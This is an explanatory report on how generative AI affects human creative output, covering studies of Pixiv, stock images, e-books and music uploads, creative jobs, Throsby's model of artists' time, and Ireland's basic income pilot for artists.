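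The most complete study of the question is *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* by Kim, Jin and Lee (2026). They collected tens of millions of posts from Pixiv, the largest website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. On 3 October 2022, an American company launched NovelAI's image generator, which could draw in that style for as little as $10 a month. Other generators were already available, but they were used less on Pixiv. By July 2025, almost 360,000 Pixiv posts carried a NovelAI tag, compared with about 12,000 for Midjourney.

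Uploads also rise and fall with holidays and new television series, so the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, as in the study of students' mathematics homework, with comic artists as the less exposed group. Comic artists were less exposed because early generators gave a different result each time, even for the same prompt. A character's guitar might change from one picture to the next, which would spoil a comic but not a single illustration. In November 2022, AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv and only 4% of new comics.

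Kim and colleagues then followed incumbents (people who had posted before the launch), 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists, from April 2021 to March 2023. In an invented example, illustrators' monthly posts fall from 100 to 81 and comic artists' from 100 to 90. Something has reduced both groups' posting by 10%, and illustrators' posts have fallen a further 10%, since 81 is nine-tenths of 90. Kim and colleagues would attribute only the further fall to AI.

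In simplified form, the equation is:

**log(expected posts) = b × (1 for an illustrator after the launch, otherwise 0) + the creator's usual level + that month's level for the creator's main subject**

The last term allows for changes such as a new series making *Naruto* more popular. The researchers estimated *b* at −0.107. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage change is e^(−0.107) − 1, or about −10.1%. Illustrators therefore posted 10.1% less than they would have if they had followed the same path as comic artists. The average illustrator posted 1.56 works a month, so this is about one fewer picture every six months.

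In the months before the launch, the two groups' trends did not differ significantly. Afterwards, illustrators fell behind by 5% to 18%, depending on the month. This makes it more likely that the launch caused the gap, although anything else that affected only illustrators that autumn would look the same.

### Who cut back most

After the launch, illustrators who linked to a commercial site in most of their posts, usually to sell subscriptions or books, posted 14.3% less relative to comic artists who did the same. Other illustrators posted 9.4% less relative to non-commercial comic artists. This relative fall was larger for commercial illustrators because commercial comic artists' posts rose by about 12% relative to those of other comic artists. Measured against non-commercial comic artists, commercial illustrators' posts fell by only about 4%, less than other illustrators' posts did.

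The pattern is clearer when illustrators are grouped by how often they had been posting. The busiest 1%, who had posted more than 12 works a month, cut back by about 15%. The groups between the top 1% and the median cut back by 7% to 10%. The least active half, who had posted about once a month or less, increased their posts by 7%. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details, but they call this speculative because their data do not show whether artists used AI this way.

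### Lost attention

Pixiv users can save a picture to a personal collection by bookmarking it. After the launch, illustrations received between 28.5% and 32.4% fewer new bookmarks a month than expected based on the trend for comics. This matters to artists who sell subscriptions to their fans, and presumably also to those who just want people to like their work. The comparison is a little less reliable than the one for posts, because illustrations and comics had already diverged in the two months before the launch. The researchers attribute this to an unusually large comics fair in August 2022.

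If competition from AI caused the losses, they should be largest where AI pictures were most common. Most art on Pixiv is fan art, so the researchers compared franchises. For each franchise, they took the number of AI illustrations that newcomers posted per month after the launch and divided it by the number of all illustrations posted per month before the launch. The video game *Genshin Impact* had one of the highest ratios, while the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen* had almost no AI pictures.

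By their estimates, a franchise with one new AI picture for every two earlier illustrations would lose a further 45% of its bookmarks per post and a further 7% of its uploads, compared with a franchise with no AI pictures. The bookmark result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the upload result could be (p = 0.075). So there is good evidence that AI pictures drew viewers away from human ones, and weaker evidence that this is why artists posted less.

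Some illustrators changed their subjects instead, though only slightly. The 15% whose usual tags, such as "black hair" or "school uniform", were most popular with AI users cut back on the most AI-heavy tags. They had been using these about 20% of the time, and reduced this by about two percentage points. The 15% whose franchises had the most AI pictures also drew a wider range of franchises, as when someone who drew only Pokémon starts drawing *Naruto* too. Compared with other illustrators, they covered an extra 0.06 franchises a month, or one more for every 17 artists.

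### What the Pixiv data leave out

An illustrator who stops uploading to Pixiv may be drawing just as much, either for paying subscribers on another site or privately, so Pixiv's records can't show whether she has stopped drawing.

Comic artists were also exposed to AI, though less than illustrators, and about a fifth of them posted a substantial number of illustrations. If AI discouraged comic artists too, the true fall among illustrators was larger than 10%. The fall was smaller if viewers tired of AI illustrations moved to comics and encouraged comic artists.

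The data also stop in March 2023, six months after the launch, because Pixiv changed its rules on AI pictures that May. Artists could become discouraged within six months, but they might need longer to change careers or recover. Repeating the study today would be difficult because newer generators are much better at keeping a character the same from panel to panel, so comic artists would no longer make a good comparison group.

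### Stock photographs

A market where customers pay for pictures offers a more direct test of competition. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a large website that sells stock images, the generic pictures that businesses and journalists use to illustrate their pages. In December 2022 the site began to accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but it still banned AI images that showed real brands or were meant for news. This let the researchers compare searches such as "tennis ball", where AI images were allowed, with searches such as "Starbucks", where they were not. They used 1,841 search terms, covering about 3.3 million images.

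The table gives their newest estimates, from Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

| Change after the site allowed AI images | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

This is the best evidence of crowding out, because customers bought more pictures in total but fewer made without AI. Every picture cost the same, so customers were not choosing AI images to save money. They evidently found AI images that suited them at least as well as those made without AI.

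Some of the 29% may not have left, because a photographer who switches entirely to AI also drops out of the count of artists working without it. Others may have moved from subjects like tennis balls to branded ones, where AI could not compete, which would exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of market.

The quality of images made without AI rose by 2%, as estimated by a model that predicts from an image's content whether it will sell. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), Goldberg says that the artists who left were probably the weaker ones, and that this is what people usually hope competition will do. That is probably good for buyers. But a person who sells a mediocre photograph now and then is still doing something creative, so when such people leave, the market has less human creative activity even if the average quality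 rises.

The newest version also reports that AI images are concentrated in a narrow range of styles and subjects, while people working without AI have moved into niches. Pixiv's illustrators made a similar move, as did some painters after photography arrived. But niches may not stay safe for long. The 2025 version found that production in small, specialised markets had shifted almost completely to AI.

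### Photographers and artists who withheld their work

In the summer of 2020, the free stock photo website Unsplash released a set of 25,000 images for training AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the set with similar photographers whose pictures were not. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, the first group then uploaded about 40% fewer new images, and more of them left the site.

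Competition cannot have caused the decline, at least at first, because the public had no good image generators in 2020. Any generator that came later would compete with photographers in both groups. The photographers seem to have objected to the use of their work or wanted to protect its value, though nobody asked them about their reasons. Those whose pictures were in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash's paid service, which bars AI training. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual users, and the decline grew after August 2022, when people could see what the training was for.

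Many of them also posted on Instagram, where their activity did not change significantly, so they had not moved their pictures there. If they had been taking far fewer photographs, their Instagram posts would probably have fallen too. It therefore seems likely that they took many of the missing pictures but did not publish them. The researchers estimate that the release made new images on Unsplash about 4% less varied over three years.

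Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found the same combination on DeviantArt, one of the largest art websites. On 11 November 2022, DeviantArt introduced its own image generator and by default made every member's work available for training. Many artists were furious, and the site reversed the default two days later. Lin followed artists featured on DeviantArt's daily page. After the launch, digital artists who did not use AI posted 21% less than before, relative to people who made jewellery, dolls and other crafts. Those who also used Instagram showed no similar fall there. Lin concludes that the artists were making as much as ever but withholding work from DeviantArt, and found no evidence that AI pictures had taken viewers from them.

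A site's policy can also have the opposite effect. Fu, Huang and Ghose studied two art sites: LOFTER, which added an image generator, and another that banned AI art. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026) reports that creators became less active on LOFTER and more active on the other site. Creators worried most about being replaced, the poor quality of AI pictures, and copyright. An early draft of the research, which Lin cites, reported a fall of 40% to 50% on LOFTER. The fall persisted after LOFTER removed the tool, so the tool's pictures could hardly have been the only cause. The rise on the site with the ban may not be new work at all, since some artists had probably moved there from sites that welcomed AI.

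| Site | What happened | Change in posts by people not using AI | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixiv | An outside company launched a generator | −11% | Competition for viewers, perhaps with some protest |
| Stock-image site | AI images went on sale | −15% | Competition for buyers |
| Unsplash | Pictures entered a training set | −40% | Protest or protecting one's work |
| DeviantArt | The site launched a generator and opened members' work to training | −21% | Protest |
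| LOFTER | The site launched a generator | −40% to −50% | Mostly protest |

The Pixiv figure is slightly larger than 10.1% because it leaves out the few AI pictures that incumbents posted. Artists reacted more strongly to a site's own decisions than to competition. Part of the gap comes from which artists were studied, because the DeviantArt study covered successful ones, and on Pixiv the busiest artists also cut back most. It also makes sense that people would react faster to an insult than to a slow loss of viewers.

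Creators who left a site in protest may have kept creating, and the site can win them back by asking for their consent or paying them. Neither step would bring back customers who prefer AI-generated images. The figures for competition from AI are therefore more relevant to the future of creative work, even though they are smaller.

### Newcomers with generators

Among established artists on Pixiv, only 0.49% of illustrators and 0.27% of comic artists used AI for more than half of the works they posted after the launch. On DeviantArt, about 11% of the artists Lin studied adopted AI, but Lin counted anyone with even one picture tagged as AI. Established artists who adopted it posted 55% to 60% more than before.

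Most AI pictures on Pixiv came from people who first posted after the launch. Within six months, 23,145 new illustrators who mainly used AI had started posting. They averaged 15.3 works a month, against 1.6 for incumbents. That comparison understates how active incumbents were, because their average covers up to two years and includes months between posts when they uploaded nothing. New illustrators who did not use AI posted 3.1 works a month, so a fairer estimate is that AI multiplied a newcomer's output by about five.

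Of these newcomers, 109,495 did not use AI, nearly five for every one who did. So people were still taking up drawing, or at least starting to share their drawings publicly, in the first months of cheap AI art. Kim and colleagues do not report how many newcomers join in a normal half-year.

By a rough calculation from their figures, AI users added almost three illustrations for every one lost. Newcomers using AI posted about 115,000 a month. Incumbents had been posting around 400,000 a month, so a 10% fall is about 40,000.

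### Books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied e-books on Amazon, which has about two-thirds of the world market. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026).

The researchers ran AI-detection software on over 50,000 randomly chosen books. They found AI text in almost none of those published before 2023, 30% of those from 2023, 45% of those from 2024, and more than 60% by late 2025. The number of books without detected AI text stayed stable. The totals are consistent with this, since 40% of 300,000 is 120,000, about as many books of all kinds as Amazon was adding each month in late 2022.

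Established authors have not published less either. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), a later version of the paper, reports that people who were publishing before chatbots have released more books since, while their output without AI has held steady. Some of them evidently added AI-assisted books to their usual ones.

The difference from Pixiv may be partly because most AI books attract few readers. The researchers measured a book's quality mainly by how many people had rated it, and AI books did much worse. Much of this gap exists because inexperienced and less popular authors are more likely to use AI. When the researchers compared books with and without AI by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed considerably between 2023 and 2025. If it closes, established authors may face the competition that illustrators already face.

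The study had no unaffected group of books for comparison, so it could have missed a modest loss. Monthly releases were already growing before ChatGPT, from around 80,000–100,000 in 2020 to about 120,000 by the end of 2022, so human-written books might have kept increasing without AI. Detection software may also overlook light use of AI, which would inflate the count of purely human books.

The surge is largely confined to self-published e-books on Amazon and would not have been noticeable in bookshops. Registrations of ISBNs, the numbers that publishers use to identify books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. American copyright registrations have not surged either.

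Another study, *Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books*, is more pessimistic. As Krass describes it in *AI-Assisted Writing*, the study examined 14,419 self-published novels in popular genres. Those with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the titles but only 12% of copies sold. Books without AI text lost the most ground in the sales rankings in genres where AI was common, which is a sign of competition for readers. The total catalogue grew 38-fold between January 2023 and March 2026, while quarterly sales grew sevenfold. The 38-fold increase doesn't by itself show that publication sped up, because a catalogue accumulates, and one that started near zero would have grown enormously even at a constant rate of publication.

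### Music

AI has gone furthest in music, at least by number of works. In July 2026, Europa Press' *La música generada con IA supera ya el 50%* (2026) reported that AI-generated tracks made up more than half of new daily uploads to Deezer, a French streaming service. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) puts the number at 90,000 a day. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that by October Deezer had detected more than 42 million such tracks and excluded them from its recommendations.

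These figures suggest musicians have not stopped uploading. In January 2025 Deezer was receiving about 10,000 AI tracks a day, a tenth of the total, leaving about 90,000 others. If 90,000 AI tracks a day are now slightly more than half of the total, the number of others is slightly under 90,000. The figures rule out a collapse, but they are too rounded to show a small fall.

The new tracks have so far taken little listening time from other music, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. Deezer plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months. Uploading songs for bots to play in order to collect royalties raises the count of new tracks, but it is not creative activity in any useful sense. Some AI music does reach people, though. Deezer's own data, reported by Wendel (2026) in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, show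 that 57% of people have fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users think they have none.

### How the answer depends on who counts

Whether creative output has risen or fallen depends mainly on whether works made with AI count.

| | Without AI-made works | With AI-made works |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrations on Pixiv | About 10% fewer from incumbents | Almost three added for each one lost |
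| Stock images | 15% fewer new images | 136% more |
| E-books on Amazon, 2022 to late 2025 | Roughly stable | Nearly three times as many a month |
| Uploads to Deezer, January 2025 to July 2026 | Roughly stable | Up by as much as 80% |

The increase is much smaller if we count people instead of works. On the stock-image site, the number of active artists rose by 47% while the number of images more than doubled. A few people can also produce a very large number of works. Krass mentions Bill Johns, who has 445 books for sale on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, and tries to add ten a week, the most that Amazon allows. Another author, Coral Hart, published 200 AI-written romances in a year under 21 pen names, so a researcher who counted author names would count Hart as 21 creators.

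Only some of these makers would count as creators if the test is whether a person's own judgement shaped the work. Someone who spends an evening revising one picture of a *Genshin Impact* character has a good claim. Johns, who has to finish a book every 17 hours to meet his target, can hardly have read them all closely.

None of these studies measured hours, so we cannot use them to estimate *d*, the creative time that people give up or hand to AI. If the 40,000 pictures a month missing from Pixiv were never drawn, the newcomers would make up the lost hours only if their 115,000 AI pictures each took at least a third as long as one drawn by hand. For an illustration that takes six hours by hand, that means two hours per AI picture, and few people who post every other day with a generator are likely to spend that long on each. If the illustrators kept drawing but stopped posting, as the artists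 on DeviantArt seem to have done, no hours were lost and any time the newcomers spent was a gain.

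## How does a fall in paid creative work affect how much people create?

An illustrator who loses her paying clients has to earn the money some other way, and the new job takes up hours she used to spend drawing. Pay therefore affects how much people create, even if they would happily do it for nothing. Paid creative work has shrunk in several American industries since 2022, although AI is only one of the likely causes. The best evidence on how money affects the time people spend creating comes from Ireland, where the government ran a lottery among artists and paid the winners a weekly income.

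### Creative jobs and earnings

Politano (2026) reports in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and publishing lost more than 70,000. The only comparable losses came with the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but there was no general recession this time.

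Politano also mentions mergers in Hollywood, production moving abroad, and audiences leaving for social media. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting staff for decades, and strikes by writers and actors stopped much of Hollywood's work in 2023. His clearest evidence for AI's influence is that every digital part of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is still growing. But social media probably takes time away from watching films rather than from going to concerts, so the same pattern could have appeared without AI. His figures also cover whole industries, so they include a studio's accountants as well as its writers.

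Christos Makridis (2026, *Journal of Cultural Economics*) tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing artistic occupations where language models could do or help with many of the tasks to those where they could do or help with few. In the first period after late 2022, pay in the more exposed occupations did not clearly fall relative to the others, and by some estimates it rose slightly. Employment may have grown more slowly there, but that result depended on the method. Hours changed more clearly than earnings, and one explanation he offers is that artists were trying out more drafts and versions. If they worked longer for the same money, their hourly pay fell.

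Politano and Makridis could both be right. Average pay covers only people who still have work, so it can hold steady while jobs disappear. Makridis also compared artists with other artists, which would hide any loss that affected all of them equally. He measured exposure to language models, so he may have underestimated the risk to illustrators, who compete with image generators.

*How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), by Adobe, which sells creative software and AI tools, reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart. But postings can rise while jobs fall, for instance if staff leave more often, and six months is too short to establish a trend.

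### What surveys of illustrators and photographers can show

Payroll figures leave out many freelancers, so trade associations have surveyed them. In a 2026 survey of 549 illustrators by Britain's Association of Illustrators, 46% said they had lost work to AI, up from 32% in 2025. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) reports that the association also found tighter budgets and changing briefs.

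The 549 respondents chose whether to answer, and those who had lost work had more reason to. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about four percentage points, may therefore understate the error. In its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators said it would use the answers in campaigning and in talks with government. But it also asked people unaffected by AI to reply, which may have reduced the bias.

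PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that about 600 of the estimated 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers replied to a survey, and that 58% of those who replied, or about 350 people, had lost work to AI. If none of the other members had lost work, the share among all members would be 12%, and if all of them had, it would be 92%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out.

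The photographers who replied also reported that their income had risen by 10% in a year. They may have found other clients or raised their prices. The 58% includes photographers who lost one small job as well as any who lost their whole living. Some may also be wrong about why they lost work, since clients who stop calling rarely explain why.

These surveys are good evidence that hundreds of illustrators and photographers believe they have lost work to AI. The rise from 32% to 46% is more informative than either figure alone, because much of the bias from who chose to reply cancels out if similar people replied in both years. But the rise would be misleading if illustrators became more likely to reply as they grew angrier about AI.

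### Throsby's model of the working artist

Standard economic theory treats work as something people dislike and do for money. The economist David Throsby replaced this assumption for artists in *A Work-Preference Model of Artist Behaviour* (1994). In his model, artists enjoy making art and take other jobs to support themselves. In the strong version, an artist spends as many hours as possible on art while still earning a minimum income.

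Suppose she works *H* hours a week in all. Art pays her *a* an hour, another job pays *n*, and she needs an income of *M*. If she spends *A* hours on art, she has *H* − *A* left for the other job, so she needs:

**aA + n(H − A) = M**

Solving for *A* gives:

**A = (nH − M) / (n − a)**

This applies when *n* is larger than *a* and the answer is between zero and *H*. The top of the fraction is the money she would have left over if she never made art. The bottom is what each hour of art costs her in lost wages.

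A hypothetical artist works 50 hours a week and needs to earn $600. Art pays her $10 an hour, and her other job pays $20. If she worked only at the other job, she would earn $1,000, which is $400 more than she needs. Each hour she moves to art lowers her income by $10, so she can spend up to 40 hours on art and still earn $600.

| Case | Art pay per hour | Other pay per hour | Weekly income needed from work | Hours of art |
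|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | $20 | $600 | 40 |
| Art pay halves | $5 | $20 | $600 | 26.7 |
| Art pay disappears | $0 | $20 | $600 | 20 |
| Art pay halves and other pay falls too | $5 | $15 | $600 | 15 |
| Art pay halves and other pay doubles | $5 | $40 | $600 | 40 |
| Art pay halves, but she gets a grant of $200 a week | $5 | $20 | $400 | 40 |

In an example where an artist also has another job, halving her art pay cuts her time for art by a third, although she likes making it as much as before. If nobody pays for her art, she still makes it for 20 hours a week, because her other job pays enough to leave her the time. Productivity gains elsewhere could restore her hours by raising her wages in the other job, but those wages would have to double to make up for the halving of her art pay. If AI lowers both kinds of pay, her art hours fall to 15 a week. A grant reduces the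 amount she has to earn, so it gives her time for art even if the market for her work does not recover.

The formula assumes that she can sell as much art as she likes at the going rate. More often, illustrators who lose work to AI get fewer commissions while the rate stays the same. If art still pays $10 an hour but only for ten hours a week, she earns $100 from it and has to work 25 hours elsewhere to reach $600. That leaves 25 hours for art, 15 of them unpaid.

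Artists depend on several kinds of work for their income. Throsby and Katya Petetskaya found that professional artists in Australia had an average income of A$54,500 in 2021–22 (reported in Nicholson 2024, *Creative work still doesn't pay the bills*). Of this, A$23,200 came from creative work, A$15,300 from related work such as teaching, and A$16,000 from outside the arts.

But few artists are as single-minded as the strong version assumes. A weaker version, in which artists also care about money beyond the minimum they need, fits the evidence better. *Living Art*, which applies the model to Australian artists, finds that they respond to pay both inside and outside the arts. So an artist whose art pay falls may cut back on art more than she has to, because other work now pays relatively better.

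Artists can also switch to a kind of art that still pays. Politano describes how file-sharing and then streaming reduced musicians' earnings from recordings, so songs increasingly served to advertise concerts and merchandise. Musicians who tour longer are still doing creative work, but they may have less time to write songs.

### Ireland's lottery for artists

Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts tested the model's prediction about grants. More than 9,000 people applied in spring 2022, and officials judged 8,206 of them eligible. A lottery gave 2,000 of these a taxable €325 a week, with no requirement to produce anything. It placed about 1,000 others in a control group, whose members received only €650 a year for answering surveys. In *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)*, Feldkircher and O’Donnell (2024) compared changes in how the two groups spent their weeks between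 October 2022 and October 2023.

| Hours per week | Recipients, 2022 | Recipients, 2023 | Control group, 2022 | Control group, 2023 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making work, including practice and rehearsal | 21.3 | 23.9 | 21.6 | 20.4 | +3.8 |
| Research and experimentation | 9.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 8.8 | +2.2 |
| Paid work outside the arts | 8.4 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 10.3 | −2.7 |

Recipients spent almost eight more hours a week on their creative practice, including training and administration, than they would have without the money. By October 2023, 79% of recipients had finished something new in the previous six months, compared with 69% of the control group.

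The gap was wider after two years. Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025) reports that recipients spent 11 more hours a week on creative practice than the control group, including 5.3 more hours making work. Recipients were making work for nearly 24 hours a week, about the same as a year earlier, while the control group had fallen to 19. About half of the 5.3-hour difference therefore came from recipients doing more than they had at the start, and half from the control group doing less. The share of the control group who had done no work in the arts for six months more than doubled, from 6% to 13.5%, while the share of recipients stayed at around 5%.

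The control group's decline is what Throsby's model predicts when artists find it harder to earn a living. One member blamed a lack of money and places to work. AI may have contributed, since image generators spread during the same two years, but high inflation may have too, and the reports do not separate these causes.

### How far to trust the hours

Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of rich and poor artists, but the experiment had flaws. The lottery first assigned some people to the control group, and 408 of them declined to take part, compared with 27 of those offered the money. The researchers drew replacements and measured changes rather than levels, which should remove most of the resulting difference between the groups. Participants also reported their own hours, and knew that good results might persuade the government to continue the scheme.

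About six of the extra hours a week that recipients reported are also unexplained. In the first year, recipients gained almost eight hours a week of creative practice and one hour of leisure relative to the control group, but gave up only 2.7 hours of work outside the arts. Feldkircher and O'Donnell found no change in sleep, housework, caring or exercise. Some of the missing time may have come from changes too small to detect, but recipients may also have overestimated how much time they spent on their art.

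A similar scheme in New York State produced a smaller and more plausible increase. From 2022 to 2024, it gave 2,400 low-income artists $1,000 a month for 18 months, choosing them by a lottery that gave people from disadvantaged groups a better chance. Noonan and Woronkowicz (2026), in *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*, adjusted for those unequal chances and compared recipients with unsuccessful applicants. Recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art and 2.4 fewer on work outside the arts, which together would add only an hour or two to their total working week.

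This study is also weaker than the Irish one in that only 23% of unsuccessful applicants answered the survey, compared with 56% of recipients, although the researchers weighted the answers to allow for this. Both schemes began as the arts were recovering from the pandemic, when money may have made an unusually large difference. A reasonable estimate from the two schemes together is that recipients spent an extra three to five hours a week making art. The Irish figure of 11 hours includes administration, so it is better read as an upper limit.

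### What artists did with the money

The strong version of Throsby's model, in which artists care only about time for art, predicts a larger change than either scheme produced. The Irish payment of €325 a week equals about 16 hours' pay at €20 an hour, before tax. The average recipient began with only 8.4 hours a week of work outside the arts, so the model predicts that recipients would give up most of it, but they gave up only two hours.

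Many of them needed the money for other things. In October 2023, 54% of the control group could not afford at least two items on a list of basics such as adequate heating, compared with 33% of recipients. Recipients also spent €550 more a month on their practice, mostly on equipment and materials. In the model, this means they raised *M*, the income they aimed for, as soon as they could afford to live a little better.

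The Irish recipients also earned about €500 a month more from art than the control group and €280 less from other work (Sanders and Piggott, 2026, *What happens when you give artists free money?*). In New York, recipients' earnings from other work fell by about $3,700 a year, but it is unclear from the study whether their earnings from art changed. The Irish result suggests that some artists were short of time and equipment rather than customers. If artists lose customers to AI, they may still make more art when they have extra time, but they will be less likely to earn more from it.

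A grant and a pay cut both change how much an artist can afford, but a pay cut also lowers what an hour of art earns compared with other work. Artists who care about money may therefore respond more strongly to a fall in pay than these experiments suggest. Kim and colleagues found that illustrators on Pixiv posted less after an AI image generator appeared, but their data do not show whether lost income was the reason.

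### The scheme since the pilot

The Irish pilot was due to end in August 2025, but a new minister extended it to February 2026, according to BIEN's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025). In October 2025 the government announced a permanent successor. Like the pilot, it will pay €325 a week to 2,000 people, but another 2,000 will replace them after three years.

Ireland's basic income programme for artists has started slowly. *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people applied by the May 2026 deadline, but the government had selected only 1,247 by early December. Officials are waiting to settle appeals from rejected applicants before they fill the remaining places, and *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that some artists will get nothing until 2027.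 Some rejected applicants say the process was opaque. Baker, who supports basic income, points out that although the programme is called "permanent", everyone in it receives the money only temporarily. This could limit creative work, because an artist who expects the money to stop may keep a job she would otherwise leave.

The pilot cost taxpayers roughly €19 for each extra hour of creative practice, and €40 for each extra hour spent making work. The state paid about €21.9 million in 2024, after the tax it got back and savings on other benefits, according to the Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over 100 million*. That is about €11,000 for each recipient, and recipients reported 11 extra hours of creative practice a week. If they overstated their hours, each hour cost more. These figures leave out benefits such as better mental health, which the government counted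 when it concluded that the pilot was worth the money.

### Would other people do the same?

The Irish scheme chose recipients at random from artists who applied, rather than from the general population. Applicants had to provide two pieces of evidence of their creative work, such as proof of income from art or a place in a curated exhibition. They were already spending more than 21 hours a week making work before the money could have changed much. In the formula for creative hours, they had an unusually high *c*, the share of kept time that a person spends creating.

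An American experiment gave $1,000 a month, the same amount as the New York scheme, to people who were not chosen for being artists. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) compared 1,000 people on low incomes who received this payment for three years with a group who received $50 a month. The people with the larger payment worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and did not seem to replace that work with other productive activities. If they spent 7% of the freed time on creating, the generous average used earlier, they would have gained about five minutes of creative time a week, compared with almost four hours for New York's artists.

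The comparison is imperfect because a study of employment may count an evening of painting as leisure. A guaranteed income also doesn't always give people more free time. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed 30 randomised American trials and found that the share of people in work rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. This average is less reliable than it looks because American pilots have mostly been small, but it gives no reason to expect that most people would leave their jobs to write or paint.

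But some people outside the arts would behave like the Irish artists. An accountant who writes novels at night has the same reason to cut her accounting hours, and she may never have applied for an artists' scheme. Sanders and Piggott also think a lasting income for artists may lead more people to become artists. The pilot could not measure this because it chose only from people who had applied at the start. Falling pay could have the opposite effect by persuading a school-leaver who draws well to study something else, and a survey of illustrators who lost work would not include her.

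Most people who create are not paid for it, so a fall in pay does not affect them directly. But professionals spend so much longer on creative work that when a few of them cut back, it is hard for everyone else to make up the lost hours. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, of whom 14 are artists, about their share of the American labour force in 1990. Each artist creates for 24 hours a week. If falling pay leads them to cut that time by a third, as in the example where art pay halves, the town loses 112 creative hours a week. To replace those hours, the other 986 workers would each have to create for almost seven minutes more a week. On the earlier estimates, that is at least twice the creative time the average AI user gains from the time AI saves.

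## Do people still want to create when a machine can do it?

Most people who write, draw or play music earn nothing from it, so they must have reasons other than money. They may enjoy the activity itself, which psychologists call intrinsic motivation. They may want to express something of their own, or to be the first to do something or the best at it.

AI most directly threatens the motivation of people who create to be first or best. A theorem has only one first proof, and no human can now hope to beat the best chess program. People can still enjoy an evening with a sketchbook, and anyone who wants to express their own thoughts still has to supply them. But people often create for more than one reason. A pianist may love practising and also want to win competitions, and she may enjoy practising less once winning seems pointless.

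Many people still want to create. The Japan Productivity Center's *「レジャー白書2026」（速報版）* (2026), an annual report on leisure, surveyed 3,279 people aged 15 to 79 in February 2026 about what they had done in the past year and what they would like to take up or continue.

| Activity | Did it in 2025 | Want to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing fiction or poetry | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| Drawing, painting or sculpting | 6.5% | 8.9% |
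| Playing a Western instrument | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| Making or editing videos | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Pottery | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The average number of leisure activities people wanted to do fell from 15.0 in 2019 to 12.0 in 2025. The fall began before generative AI spread, and the count includes travel and sport, so these figures can't show whether AI has weakened the wish to create.

### Work made alone and work made with AI

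In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg asked 651 American and British adults to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. All used AI at least twice a week, and most had made both works without pay. The table shows average ratings from the second of three studies, which had 250 British participants.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Made alone | Made with AI |
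|---|---|---|
| Felt authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| Felt that the work reflected who they were | 5.43 | 4.15 |
| Felt that the work contained their love | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| Had positive feelings, such as pride | 5.47 | 4.56 |
| Made it for intrinsic reasons, such as learning | 4.81 | 4.21 |
| Felt guilty | 1.41 | 1.84 |
| Thought the work was of good quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |

Feeling authentic meant feeling like oneself rather than wearing a "false-face". The love score averages answers to three questions, including whether people agreed that "It contains love". People in the American studies also felt less authentic with AI, and the one American study that measured love found a smaller gap in love scores, 5.81 against 4.69.

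Self-expression dropped more than enjoyment when people worked with AI. The three ratings most closely related to self-expression were more than a point lower, while positive feelings were 0.9 lower and intrinsic motivation 0.6 lower. People still reported slightly more than moderate positive feelings about working with AI, and very little guilt.

Part of the difference may come from effort, since people had worked less hard on the pieces they made with AI. When Carson and colleagues accounted for effort, the gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared, but people still felt less authentic and less positive about their AI-assisted work. Someone who spends a month on an AI-assisted film might therefore be as motivated as if she were making it alone, yet feel it is less her own.

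The main weakness is that people had chosen when to use AI. Suppose a man carves a toy for his daughter by hand and uses AI to design a poster for an office party. He would probably say the toy contains more love even if AI had no effect on his feelings. The British study includes some choices like this, since 59 people recalled a craft, hobby or DIY project they had made alone, but only 25 recalled one made with AI.

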